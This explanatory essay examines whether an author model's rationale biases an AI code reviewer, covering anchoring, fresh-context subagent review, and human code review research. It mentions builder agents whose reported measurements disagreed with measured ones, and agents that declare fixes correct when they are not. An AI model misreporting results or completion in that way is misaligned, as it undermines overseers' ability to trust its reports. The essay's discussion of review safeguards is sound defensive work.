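# Does an author's explanation make a reviewing model accept flawed work?

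## What a reviewing model is shown, and what anchoring would mean

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the author opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a written description of what it does and why. Reviewers then comment, ask for corrections or approve. People used to do all of this, but language models now write and review many of the changes, so one model often judges work that another model wrote and explained.

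An author's explanation can help a reviewing model, since it may contain facts that the code does not show, but it can also persuade the model to accept a fault. Whoever sets up the review has to decide whether to include the explanation, which is difficult because it usually mixes several kinds of material.

### One small change

For example, an online shop's checkout fails whenever the payment gateway, the outside service that charges the card, is slow to respond. The owner writes to a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands): "Checkout breaks when the gateway times out. Try up to three times. Customers must never pay twice." The agent replaces one line of code with six.

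```diff
-    return gateway.charge(order)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return gateway.charge(order)
+        except Timeout:
+            sleep(2 ** attempt)
+    raise PaymentFailed(order)
```

This is the diff, the lines that a change removes and adds. It may contain a serious bug. A timeout means only that no answer came back in time, so the gateway may still have charged the card, in which case the second attempt charges it again. But the loop may be sound, if the shop's code sends a unique key with each order and the gateway ignores any request that repeats a key. The diff doesn't show whether they do this.

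A reviewer model is a language model asked to find faults in work, or to accept or reject it. It could receive any of the following.

| Material | What it holds here | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | The owner's three sentences | Intent information |
| Diff | The lines above | Evidence (the work itself) |
| Repository | The gateway client, which does or does not send a key | Evidence |
| Test results | A log of passing tests, run against a stand-in gateway that charges nobody | Evidence |
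| Commit message | "Retry gateway charge on timeout" | Intent, in the author's words |
| Pull request description | "Retries timed-out charges. Safe, because the gateway ignores duplicates. All tests pass." | Intent, rationale and a completion claim |
| Plan | "Wrap the charge in a loop; no other file needs to change" | Mostly rationale |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's working notes, with "gateways usually handle duplicates, so this should be fine" | Rationale |
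| Closing report | "Done. Checkout survives timeouts and nobody can pay twice." | Completion claim |

Intent information describes what the work should achieve and under which constraints. Rationale is the author's reasons for believing that the work is right. Evidence is whatever a reviewer can inspect or run without taking the author's word for it. A completion claim, meaning a statement that the task is done or that the tests pass, counts as rationale until a log confirms it. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, makes the same distinction. It recommends that the agent show its test output, or the command it ran and the result, instead of asserting success.

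One document can contain several kinds of statement. Each of the three sentences in the pull request description above is of a different kind, so a designer who removes the description to get rid of the argument in the middle also loses the statement of purpose. A plan's kind can change with its use. Anthropic also tells users they may give the plan to a reviewer as the standard to check the diff against, which makes it a specification. Intent stated in the author's words also differs slightly from the intent of the person who asked for the work. The commit message leaves out the owner's third sentence, so a reviewer that reads only the commit message checks the loop against an easier task than the one the owner set. Evidence has gaps too. The tests here pass because the stand-in gateway cannot charge anyone twice.

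### Reviewer models in use

Automated review of pull requests is now common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) reports that the company's own reviewer, Copilot, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Models also write much of the code that such tools review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had an AI review. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests in popular repositories with any recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by agents, though people may have looked at them without leaving a record.

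A pull request comes with a description, and these review tools use it. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) advertises that the company's coding agent, Codex, compares a pull request's stated intent with the actual diff and runs code and tests to check behaviour. Copilot also reads linked issues, where users and developers describe what they want. GitHub says this helps Copilot catch code that looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't meet the project's requirements.

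In agent teams the starting point is the opposite. The model that does the work delegates the review to a subagent, a second model instance with its own separate context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, such a subagent in Claude Code does not see the earlier conversation but does receive a task message written by the delegating model. That message can include the rationale for the work. For example, the model that wrote the retry loop might brief its reviewer with "check the retry loop; duplicates are already handled by the gateway". Claude Code also offers a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, including the reasoning. Knowing that a separate agent reviewed the work is therefore not enough to know what that agent had read.

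A person or a default setting determines what the reviewing model is shown. In the pull request, the model sees the author's account unless someone keeps it out, while in the agent team it sees the owner's request only if someone adds it.

What a reviewing model is shown affects its reviews even when no rationale is included. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of OpenAI's reviewer. It reports that most earlier attempts gave the model the diff and at most a little surrounding code, so reviews were quick but often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the program. When the team gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it execute code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. In the retry loop example, a reviewer that sees only the diff can only guess about the key. Kamalı, Haratian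 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that reviewers often lack the rationale behind a change, and they want review systems to provide it from the moment the author opens the pull request onward.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Some reviewer models give an explicit verdict. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* asks for "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A reviewer can make a false acceptance by passing flawed work, such as a loop that bills customers twice, or a false rejection by turning down sound work, such as the same loop in a shop whose code does send the key.

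Other tools only comment. Anthropic's reviewer, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, leaves the approval of pull requests to a person. Developers can still take a review with no comments as acceptance. GitHub reports that Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The two errors trade off against each other. Trębacz and colleagues want a reviewer to report a finding only when its expected value is positive, and they write that value as

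P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each C is a cost: the cost that a real catch saves, the cost of a person checking the finding, and the damage that a false alarm does. They accepted somewhat fewer catches in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy tool. The pressure the other way comes from the instruction itself. A reviewer that somebody has told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, Anthropic warns, and chasing them all leads to needless code.

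If an explanation made a reviewer more willing to accept all work, sound or flawed, false acceptances would rise and false rejections would fall, so counting only one kind of error is not very informative. Researchers therefore measure the reviewer's willingness to accept work (its criterion) separately from its ability to tell sound work from flawed work (its discriminability).

### Anchoring and its neighbours

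Four terms come up whenever people discuss how an explanation might mislead a reviewer, and writers often use them interchangeably.

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a value seen beforehand. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) listed adjustment from an anchor as one of three shortcuts people use when judging uncertain things. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of UN countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

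*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already holds. In the classic experiment, from 1960, Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, and many proposed only further triples that fitted their first guess.

Framing is the effect of wording on choice when the facts stay the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's standard example from 1981, most people preferred the safe option when the experimenters described the outcomes of a disease programme as lives saved, but preferred the gamble when they described the same outcomes as deaths.

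In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is answering at the expense of accuracy.

A rationale could cause any of these effects. In the retry example, the anchor would be the word "safe", which the reviewer reads before forming its own view. With confirmation bias, the reviewer would read that the gateway ignores duplicates, open the client file, find a comment that mentions duplicates, and stop looking. Framing requires no argument, since the author could title the same six lines "Fix checkout failures" or "Charge card up to three times". Sycophancy requires someone to agree with, so it would probably occur mainly when the rationale comes from the user or when the reviewer works in the same conversation as the author. Anchoring and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. The reference entry *Confirmation bias*, following Nickerson,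 connects that bias with anchoring and with primacy effects, the reliance on information that comes early in a process. If something similar holds for models, the order in which a reviewer reads things would matter as well as the content.

All four words, when applied to a model, describe a pattern in its answers and leave its cause open. The comparison with the wheel of fortune is also inexact. Any influence the spin has is an error because it carries no information about Africa, whereas a rationale usually carries some information that a reviewer ought to use.

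Suppose the author writes, "Safe, because client.py sends the order number as a key and the gateway drops repeats." The reviewer opens the file, finds the key, checks the gateway's documentation and accepts the loop. The rationale improved the verdict rather than biasing it, since without the pointer the reviewer might have rejected sound work. Rationale-induced anchoring is a shift in the verdict towards the author's conclusion beyond what the rationale's evidence supports.

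Probability theory says where the line runs. If R stands for the rationale,

odds(flawed, given R) = odds(flawed) × P(R if flawed) / P(R if sound)

The fraction compares how often authors write a given statement about flawed work with how often they write it about sound work. In an invented example, a reviewer puts the chance of a double charge at 40% from the diff alone, which is odds of 2 to 3, and author models write "safe to retry" above 90% of flawed loops and 95% of sound ones. The fraction is then about 0.95, and the reviewer's estimate should fall from 40% to 39%. A reviewer that lowers it to 15% has gone 24 points too far. A model that explains everything it writes in the same confident tone pushes the fraction towards 1, so its assurances are almost no evidence that the work is sound. A pointer to a specific line is stronger evidence once the reviewer has checked it, because an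 author whose code sends no key cannot point to the line that sends it.

A reviewer can also make the opposite error. If it discounts every explanation, including the one that contains the file name, it departs from the same formula and rejects sound work.

### Three views, and what divides them

One view is that the reviewer should get the work and the criteria but not the author's reasoning, which is how Anthropic describes review by a subagent in a fresh context. Another is that the reviewer must know what the change is meant to achieve, because it can't recognise a missing requirement without having read the requirements. A third is that the reviewer should also see the author's reasons, but only after judging the work independently, and should treat them as claims to check.

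The first two are compatible if someone can separate intent from argument, which is fiddly, as the three-sentence description above shows. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about facts. The most basic question is whether reading an author's reasons makes a reviewer detect fewer errors. If it does, the cause could be the words themselves or the session that author and reviewer share. The remedies differ, because a new session doesn't make a description less persuasive. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of teaching slides, lists separate benefits of a fresh context, including two that don't depend on hiding a rationale: the reviewer did not choose the implementation, and old tool logs no longer compete for its attention.

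Leaving out the author's reasons can also make a reviewer miss faults, or reject sound work because the reviewer lacks a fact that only the author knew. Another question is whether a warning, a rewrite of the author's text or an independent check could protect a reviewer that does read the reasons. If one of those works, there is much less reason to withhold them.

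## The case for withholding the author's reasoning

### The work has to stand without its explanation

People who want to withhold the author's reasoning argue that a reviewer should be in the same position as the people who will depend on the code. Suppose an agent writes a retry loop for a shop's payments and leaves out the key that would identify repeated orders, because it believes that gateways usually handle duplicates. If the shop's gateway doesn't, a customer can be charged twice, whatever the agent believed. Anthropic makes a similar argument for reviewing in a fresh subagent, which judges the result "on its own terms" because it has not read the reasoning behind the change.

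Withholding the author's reasoning can also help whoever maintains the loop later. Panaversity's *Multi pass review architecture*, a course text, compares a reviewer in a new session to a teammate who reads the code without knowing why the author wrote it that way. If that reviewer can't tell why the retry is safe, the maintainer probably won't be able to either. The remedy is to put the reason into the code, for example as a clearly named key or a test that fails when a repeated request charges the card again. If the reviewer had read the reason in the pull request, it would have accepted the code without that clarification.

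Panaversity gives the example of a missing null check (a test for an absent value). The author considered adding one and decided it was unnecessary. A fresh reviewer doesn't know this and asks why there is no check. If the author was right, the only loss is the time it takes to answer. Advocates of withholding accept that loss because the fresh reviewer asks the same question when the author was wrong.

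### How little a plausible explanation proves

Under the odds formula from the previous section, an explanation is weak evidence that work is sound if flawed work comes with one almost as often. In an invented example, a coding agent submits 1,000 patches (small code changes), 200 of them flawed, and gives a plausible explanation for 98% of the flawed patches and 99% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
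|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible rationale | 196 | 792 | 196 / 988 = 19.8% |
| No plausible rationale | 4 | 8 | 4 / 12 = 33.3% |
| All patches | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A reviewer that knew nothing else about a patch would put the chance of a flaw at 20%. Reading a plausible rationale should lower that estimate to 19.8%. A patch without a plausible rationale deserves more suspicion, but there are only 12 such patches.

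A plausible rationale would lower the chance of a flaw to 10% only if the agent failed to write one for more than half of its flawed patches. (If it wrote them for 88 of the 200, then 88 of the 880 patches with plausible rationales would be flawed.) Advocates of withholding doubt that language models fail anywhere near that often, since a fluent model can write a reasonable-sounding defence of almost anything. There is probably also a selection effect, because an agent that notices a flaw while working will usually fix it before submitting. The flaws that reach a reviewer are therefore mostly ones that the agent's reasoning missed or explained away. The agent in the retry example considered duplicate charges but reasoned that gateways usually handle them.

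Evidence this weak should seldom change a verdict. Suppose the team sends back any patch with more than a 15% chance of being flawed. If the reviewer has nothing else to go on, it should send back this agent's patches with or without the rationale. But if it lowers its estimate to 10% after reading the rationale, it accepts all 988 patches, including 196 flawed ones. A reviewer therefore gains almost nothing from the rationale if it weighs it correctly, and may accept many flawed patches if it gives it too much weight. This makes withholding the rationale attractive even when it's unclear how easily explanations sway models.

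This argument depends on the two percentages being close. If an author's explanations were unconvincing whenever its code was flawed, they would be real evidence about the code. An explanation that pointed to a checkable line of code would also be evidence, though advocates of withholding can reply that a reviewer with access to the repository can find the line without help.

### Where the reviewer looks

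A reviewer can't check everything a program might do, so it works from guesses about what could be wrong. The author's explanation supplies some of those guesses. In the retry example, the author raises one danger in the pull request description, that a repeated request might charge the card again, and says the gateway prevents this by ignoring duplicates.

Even if the answer is true, a reviewer that follows the author's lead may find the key in the gateway client and not check what happens after the third timeout. The loop then reports that the payment failed, though the gateway may have charged the card on the first attempt. A customer who reads that message may place a new order, with a new key, and pay twice. The loop also sleeps needlessly for four seconds after the last attempt. The explanation mentions neither problem because the author didn't think of them.

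Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says a subagent can help with blind spots because it doesn't inherit the main conversation's assumptions. It reviews the code without knowing which trade-offs the author weighed or which approaches the author rejected. *Give Claude a feedback loop*, part of an Anthropic course, says to run the final check in a fresh context so that those assumptions don't affect the verdict.

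A second set of slides from Texas, UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, works through a teaching example rather than an experiment. A user reports that cache entries leak between tenants (separate customers sharing one system) and asks an agent to fix the cache key. The agent edits the file, adds a test, sees every test pass and declares the fix correct. An independent reviewer then reports that two tenants with the same user number still share an entry. According to the slides, self-certification is weak partly because the builder's diagnosis anchors the builder's second look. They list "Sharing the builder's diagnosis helps the reviewer check the fix faster" among common misunderstandings.

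The subagent slides from the same course turn this into a rule about cost. A second agent is worth running when

P(independent find) × cost of a miss > cost of the review

and if that agent sees the same story and does the same work as the first, UT Austin argues, the probability on the left approaches zero. On this view, an explanation that leads the reviewer along the author's path wastes the money spent on the review, even if every word of it is true.

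Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also keeps its coding and review agents from sharing context beforehand. According to a second-hand account in ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, the company expects a reviewer with a clean context to examine more deeply areas that the coding agent may not have explored. It doesn't see the practice as a cure for pride of authorship, because it thinks an agent's performance depends on its context and that an agent has no ego to defend. Cognition had earlier been wary of dividing work between agents. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recalls advising most people against it ten months earlier because agents working in parallel made implicit choices that conflicted. Such conflicts do less harm in review, where an agent that only reports findings can disagree with the coding agent's choices without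 breaking anything.

A new session doesn't remove blind spots that come from training, so *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* (2026), a practitioner's guide, requires a different model as well as a fresh session. The fresh session is still needed because a different model that reads the author's account can still follow the author's path through the code.

### Fresh-context review in practice

Fresh-context review is review in a new session that does not contain the conversation in which the author did the work. The procedure is short. Someone first exports the change, so that the reviewer has a fixed object to examine. The course's review tool records committed and uncommitted edits along with any new files that version control doesn't yet track, because a plain diff can leave those out. That person then opens a new session and supplies the original request and the diff. They also tell the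 reviewer what to leave unread. Adapted to the retry loop, the commands could look like this:

```bash
git diff --staged > /tmp/retry.diff
claude -p "The owner asked for this: $(cat request.txt)
  Check /tmp/retry.diff against the request and list any faults.
  Do not open plan.md, the notes folder or the commit history."
```

The last line is needed because a reviewer with access to the repository can come across the plan. Moving the plan where the reviewer can't access it would be safer than relying on that request. The reviewer then returns its findings to the author or to a person, who decides what to do about them.

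A new session removes both the author's words and the record of the reviewer's own part in the work. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these two changes through experiments on cross-context review and on self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

The most thorough documented case of withholding an author's reasoning comes from the construction of *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 72 tasks in which coding agents program the rules of video games. Models did much of the building. Working from an authoring manual, one agent prototyped each task, another wrote a blueprint, and another built the task and an automatic judge to score solutions. A separate review agent received only an acceptance standard, and its instructions forbade it to read the manual, the reasoning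 sections of the blueprint or the construction notes.

The review agent must also rerun every measurement that the builders report. The builders hand over a calibration record, which lists how each test solution performed in every scenario. Some of those solutions are correct, and others are mutants, copies with one required capability removed, which the judge should reject. The reviewer compares its own results with the record case by case and sends the task back if anything disagrees. The reason given in the instructions is that reported readings had disagreed with measured ones more than once during the project. That fits the likelihood argument, since the builders evidently supplied wrong figures as well as right ones, although Che and colleagues don't give a rate. The builders are told in their own instructions that the reviewer will take none of their figures on trust, so they should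 report only numbers that they actually produced.

One of the reviewer's checks is for an error that the builders are likely to make without noticing. Each task should require the solver to write the game mechanic, but the mechanic is easier to calibrate in the judge, so the builders tend to end up putting it there. The reviewer replaces the solver's code with a stub that acts at random. If the game still runs and only the results get worse, with more lives lost, then the solver was never required to write the mechanic.

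Che and colleagues did not test how much withholding the author's reasoning contributes. Their ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes, cover the scoring method and the use of mutants. Of roughly 200 candidate ideas, 122 passed construction, calibration and agent review, and human annotators admitted 72 of those. The annotators also judged whether a task suited the benchmark and broadened its coverage, so the 50 they rejected can't all be assumed to have faults that the review agent missed.

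### What still reaches the reviewer

None of these arrangements withholds everything the author wrote. Besides the delegating model's task message, a fresh subagent in Claude Code receives the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. The snapshot includes recent commits, so a commit message such as "Retry gateway charge on timeout" could reach the reviewer. Users can exclude most of the instruction files. They can also turn off the snapshot, but not for the reviewer alone. Forks reveal more, because they inherit the whole conversation. Anthropic enables them by default and lets Claude start one without being asked, so a user who wants an independent review should explicitly request a subagent that doesn't inherit the conversation.

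Published review prompts differ in how much of the author's explanation they give the reviewer. skills.sh's *Adversarial review* tells the reviewer that it has no context on why anyone made the decisions in the code, and supplies only the diff and the project's conventions. Mintlify's *Code review*, documentation for the Superpowers plugin, also sends the work to a subagent, but includes a short description and the author's account of what it implemented.

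| Arrangement | What the reviewer gets | What it doesn't get | How the author's account can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent (Anthropic) | Task message, project instructions, repository snapshot | The earlier conversation | Task message, recent commits |
| Course review tool (UT Austin) | Instructions with acceptance criteria, recorded diff, read-only repository | The builder's diagnosis | Documents in the repository, the builder's replies from the second round on |
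| *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* | Specification, test file, diff | Shared history | The tests, if the builder wrote them |
| skills.sh | Project conventions, diff | Implementation guides, feature documents, READMEs | Comments in the diff |
| Superpowers (Mintlify) | Plan or requirements, the commits to compare | The earlier conversation | Account of what was implemented, description |
| GameLogicBench (Che and colleagues) | Acceptance standard, finished task, calibration record | Authoring manual, reasoning sections, construction notes | Rest of the blueprint, reported figures, version history |

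The skills.sh prompt withholds the most information. It leaves out feature documents on the grounds that the reviewer is judging code quality and not completeness, so the reviewer can't notice that the author has skipped a requirement. The course tool lets the author's reasons back in under set rules. The builder has to answer every finding, and when it disputes one, it must cite something checkable, such as an existing test, which the reviewer verifies in the next round.

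A reviewer that gets only the diff still reads some of the author's explanation, because the diff includes comments, variable names and test titles. If the agent had written "gateway drops repeats" as a comment above the loop, every reviewer in the table would have seen that claim.

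## The case for telling the reviewer what the author intended

A reviewer that doesn't know what a change is for misses skipped requirements and can't judge changes that would be right for one purpose and wrong for another.

### A timeout of 300 seconds

A company's reporting program gives up if its database takes more than 30 seconds to answer. A coding agent changes one number.

```diff
- REQUEST_TIMEOUT = 30
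+ REQUEST_TIMEOUT = 300
```

This change is a fix if the owner wrote "The year-end export takes four minutes and always fails", but a fault if the owner wrote "The site hangs whenever the database is down; make it give up sooner", because the site will now hang ten times as long. Tests that use a fast stand-in database would pass either way. A slow export in the repository would make the first request more likely, but the reviewer would still be guessing what the owner asked for.

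Suppose a reviewer sees this diff twice with the same repository, once when it is the fix and once when it is the fault. The input is identical, so the reviewer accepts with the same probability, a, in both cases.

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate = a + (1 − a) = 1

A stricter prompt lowers the acceptance rate a, but each false acceptance it prevents adds a false rejection. A more capable model does no better, because it can't distinguish these two cases however well it reads code. One sentence from the owner would be enough to distinguish them.

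Knowing the purpose also gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer that knows the change is meant for the export has a reason to search for other uses of the constant. If the constant applies to every request the program makes, the login page will now wait up to five minutes too.

If a reviewer infers the purpose from the diff, that purpose will nearly always fit the diff ("someone wanted requests to wait longer"). A commit message such as "Raise request timeout to 300 seconds" has the same weakness, because it restates the change. To find a mismatch, the reviewer needs a statement of purpose that could conflict with the code, and the owner's request is the best candidate because it came before the code. An agent's own description may also not match its code, and a reviewer has to read both to notice.

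### What human reviewers want to know

Code review researchers usually call the answer to "why was this changed?" the change's rationale, so in their work the word covers information about the author's intent as well as argument.

Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, sent a survey to 1,279 randomly chosen people at Microsoft and received 180 replies from developers, test engineers and program managers. Respondents rated 15 kinds of information by how important each was for understanding a change and how hard it was to obtain. The rationale of the change ranked first for importance and was among the easiest to obtain, provided that the author had written an informative description. Respondents had more trouble finding out whether a change was complete and whether it would break other code. The ratings cover understanding changes in general,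 but reviewing other people's changes was the situation in which most respondents (67%) said they often needed to understand a change.

Tao and colleagues also give an example from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. A reviewer understood all of a patch except one added line and asked, "Why this change here?" The line would hide the web console's panel without closing the console. The reviewer could see what the line did but couldn't tell whether anyone wanted that behaviour.

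In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. They concluded that understanding the code and the change is key to reviewing, and that the tools of the time did not meet most of reviewers' needs for understanding. Knowing a change's purpose is only one part of understanding it, so this finding supports telling the reviewer the author's intent less directly than the earlier ranking does.

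Pascarella and colleagues (2018) used discussion threads from open-source projects to study what reviewers ask, rather than what they say in surveys that they need. According to a summary in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), the study found seven main categories of information need, including rationale.

Heander and colleagues observed 10 developers in the tools department of a multinational company doing 34 real reviews. One of the researchers sat beside the developers as they worked and thought aloud. The team divided the transcripts into 1,159 passages and sorted them into seven themes by the explicit or implicit question behind each. The most common themes were assessing the implementation (315 passages), understanding the implementation (297) and choosing what to do next (179). Three other themes, understanding the rationale, understanding the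 change's context and choosing which change to review, together made up 27% of the passages.

Engineers rated rationale most important, yet relatively few of reviewers' questions were about it. The timing may explain this. Questions about rationale came early, on average between a fifth and a third of the way through a review, and reviewers rarely went back to them once they had started on the code. They apparently needed to learn the purpose once and then used it for the rest of the review. A reviewer can only notice that a change goes beyond its purpose by comparing the two. One developer, wondering "what are we trying to solve here, really?", noticed that the scope seemed to have grown and that the author had also done a bunch of other things.

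These developers also had context that a model in a new session lacks. They often knew the author and what the author was working on, and some had heard about the change in a team meeting. Several also opened the original issue, one because colleagues differ in how much they write in a commit message. A reviewer model may therefore need a fuller written explanation of a change's purpose than these developers did, though only experiments that vary a model's context can show whether it does.

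None of these four studies measured whether reviewers who knew the purpose caught more faults. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), a controlled experiment, measured both defects found and understanding of the rationale, but it varied how the change was divided. Half of its 28 participants reviewed a refactoring (a restructuring of existing code) and a new feature in a single pull request, and the other half reviewed them in two. Reviewers who received the changes separately reported fewer false issues, but they found no more defects and understood the rationale no better. The experiment gives no sign that dividing a change makes up for a missing statement of purpose, though with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest effect.

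### Which parts of an explanation are intent

Supplying intent without argument requires telling the two apart. *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan and Servant, 2019) gives the most detailed breakdown of rationale. The researchers interviewed 20 developers, who first broke rationale into parts themselves and then criticised a list of nine components taken from earlier research. Merging similar suggestions left 15 components, and the researchers surveyed another 24 developers about how often they needed, found and recorded each one.

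The table applies the 15 components to the timeout change. The examples and the last column are additions to the original list.

| Component | Question it answers | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What did you want to achieve? | Let the year-end export finish | Intent |
| Need | Why was that necessary? | It fails for every large customer | Intent |
| Benefits | What good will it do? | Staff stop running exports by hand | Intent |
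| Constraints | What limited your choices? | Logins must still fail within 30 seconds | Intent |
| Time | Why now? | The accounts close on Friday | Intent |
| Alternatives | What else could you have done? | Run the export in the background | Argument |
| Selected alternative | Why this and not the others? | One line is safer than a new job queue | Argument |
| Explanation of modifications | How does the code work? | The client disconnects at the limit | Argument |
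| Validation | How does this achieve the goal? | Exports take 240 seconds, so 300 is enough | Argument |
| Side effects | What else will it affect? | Nothing else is that slow | Argument |
| Maturity stage | How finished is it? | Ready for production | Completion claim |
| Dependency | Which other changes does it need? | The proxy's limit must rise too | Evidence, once checked |
| Location | Which files changed? | The settings file | Evidence |
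| Modifications | What exactly changed? | 30 became 300 | Evidence |
| Committer | Who changed it? | The coding agent | Evidence |

Some rows could go either way. A benefit is part of the purpose if the owner asked for it, but part of the argument if the author is promising it. An admitted side effect is a useful warning, while "nothing else is that slow" is a claim to check. One of the 20 interviewed developers drew the same line as the last column, removing validation from the list because "validation answers why the code is correct, not the rationale". The other 19 kept it, which suggests that developers who ask for a rationale usually expect both the intent and the argument.

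Developers thought goal and need were the most important components to write down, since version control already records the other important ones, such as which lines changed. They need to know the constraints several times a month on average, but constraints are among the components they are least likely to record, along with alternatives, the reasons for the chosen option and the maturity stage. If nobody wrote down that logins must fail within 30 seconds, the reviewer won't learn it even under a policy of supplying intent.

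The follow-up by Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022), *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, adds that staff changes make rationale harder to find. A coding agent whose session has closed is a little like a colleague who has left the company, unless someone kept the request it was given.

The missing facts may still exist outside the commit message. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced where developers had documented the components of the rationale for 63 commits in five open-source Java projects. Commit messages and pull requests mostly stated the goal. The need and the alternatives appeared more often in issues and pull requests, and no single type of document contained all the components.

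One of their examples comes from OkHttp, a library that programs use to send web requests. A developer removed support for ALPN, which lets a client tell a server which protocols it supports, with only the commit message "Dropping ALPN support". From the diff and that message, a reviewer would see a working feature disappear. The reason, recorded in the issues and a code comment, was that a concurrency bug in the underlying library could crash the program on Android 4.4. The issues also listed workarounds the developers had considered.

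Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to collect the sentences that express goal, need and alternatives from all of these documents. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. A team that used such a tool to brief a reviewer would miss little of the stated purpose but would have to filter out the irrelevant sentences. It would also have to remove the alternatives if it wanted to withhold the author's arguments from the reviewer.

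### What pull request descriptions go with

Guides for developers often state that a good pull request description leads to a faster or better review. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, tested such claims on about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects in five programming languages. The data come from an archive that ends in June 2019. Every project had tests and at least 200 pull requests, at least a third of them from outside contributors. Someone other than the author had reviewed each pull request in the sample.

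The researchers compiled eight recommended elements from 22 guides: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, a link to the related issue, the type of feedback wanted, the order in which to read the files, an explanation of the tests, and screenshots. The language model Llama 3.1-70B labelled which elements each description contained, and the researchers checked its labels against their own for 100 descriptions. Its average precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) was 0.85, but its precision in labelling the reason for the change was only 0.30, so they dropped that element. They also left out screenshots, which matter only for visual changes.

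They used regression models to relate the remaining six elements to six outcomes: whether the project merged the change, how long the review took, how soon the first response came, how many comments reviewers left, how many rounds of revision followed, and whether anyone reopened the pull request. One set of models included only the elements and allowed for differences between projects. Another set added controls such as the size of the diff, the author's earlier pull requests and the number of code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design. In the results for merging below, a ratio of 1 means no association and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

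| Element | Share of pull requests | Odds ratio, elements only | Odds ratio, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 54.5% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Code explanation | 55.4% | 1.12* | 1.21* |
| Link to issue | 45.2% | 1.25* | 1.09 |
| Type of feedback wanted | 16.2% | 1.65* | 1.72* |
| Reading order | 6.1% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Test explanation | 13.7% | 1.07 | 1.01 |

Pirouzkhah and colleagues describe pull requests that ask for a particular type of feedback as 64–72% more likely to be merged, but these figures are increases in the odds, not the probability. If a project merged 80% of its other pull requests, which is odds of 4 to 1, an odds ratio of 1.72 would raise the share to about 87%, and the ratio of 1.21 for code explanations would raise it to about 83%. Together, the six elements accounted for less than 1% of the variation in merge decisions.

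Stating the purpose had no significant association with merging, a disappointing result for advocates of supplying intent. It was associated with slightly more comments, more rounds of revision and longer reviews, though most effects in the study were negligible. In a survey with 57 valid responses, developers nevertheless named purpose, reason and issue links as the elements that mattered most consistently, and 60% called descriptions very or extremely important.

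Authors' reasons for their changes dropped out of the analysis, which limits what this result can show about intent. In the study's terms, "raise the timeout to 300 seconds" is a purpose and "year-end exports take four minutes" is a reason. The purpose adds little to the diff, but a reviewer could tell from the reason whether the change is a fix.

The associations that did appear may have other causes. Contributors described their changes more often in older projects and when the pull request included tests, and less often when the code had more smells, so the code that came with a description was probably a little better to begin with. The controls account for some of these differences but not for how careful an author is, and a careful author may both explain the code and get it right. Requests for a particular type of feedback were more common in large changes and from core members of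 a project, who may have more at stake in getting those changes merged.

Merging is also a poor measure of whether reviewers judged correctly, because a merged change counts as a success for the description even if the change is flawed. Code explanations could raise the odds of merging by helping reviewers understand sound code or by leading them to accept faults, and the ratio would look the same either way. The strongest support for supplying intent therefore remains the pair of identical diffs, backed by what reviewers say they need.

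### Reviewing a design

A design review happens before the code exists, so the reviewer has no diff to read or tests to run. Instead, the reviewer compares the proposal with its constraints and with the alternatives.

Suppose the team proposes to keep the year-end export as one long request with a 300-second limit. A reviewer that reads only the proposal would probably recommend running the export in the background and emailing the customer a link, a common solution for slow work. But the company may have promised never to store customers' records outside the database, and a background job would have to save a file. If the reviewer isn't told about that promise, it turns down a sound design and suggests one that the company can't use.

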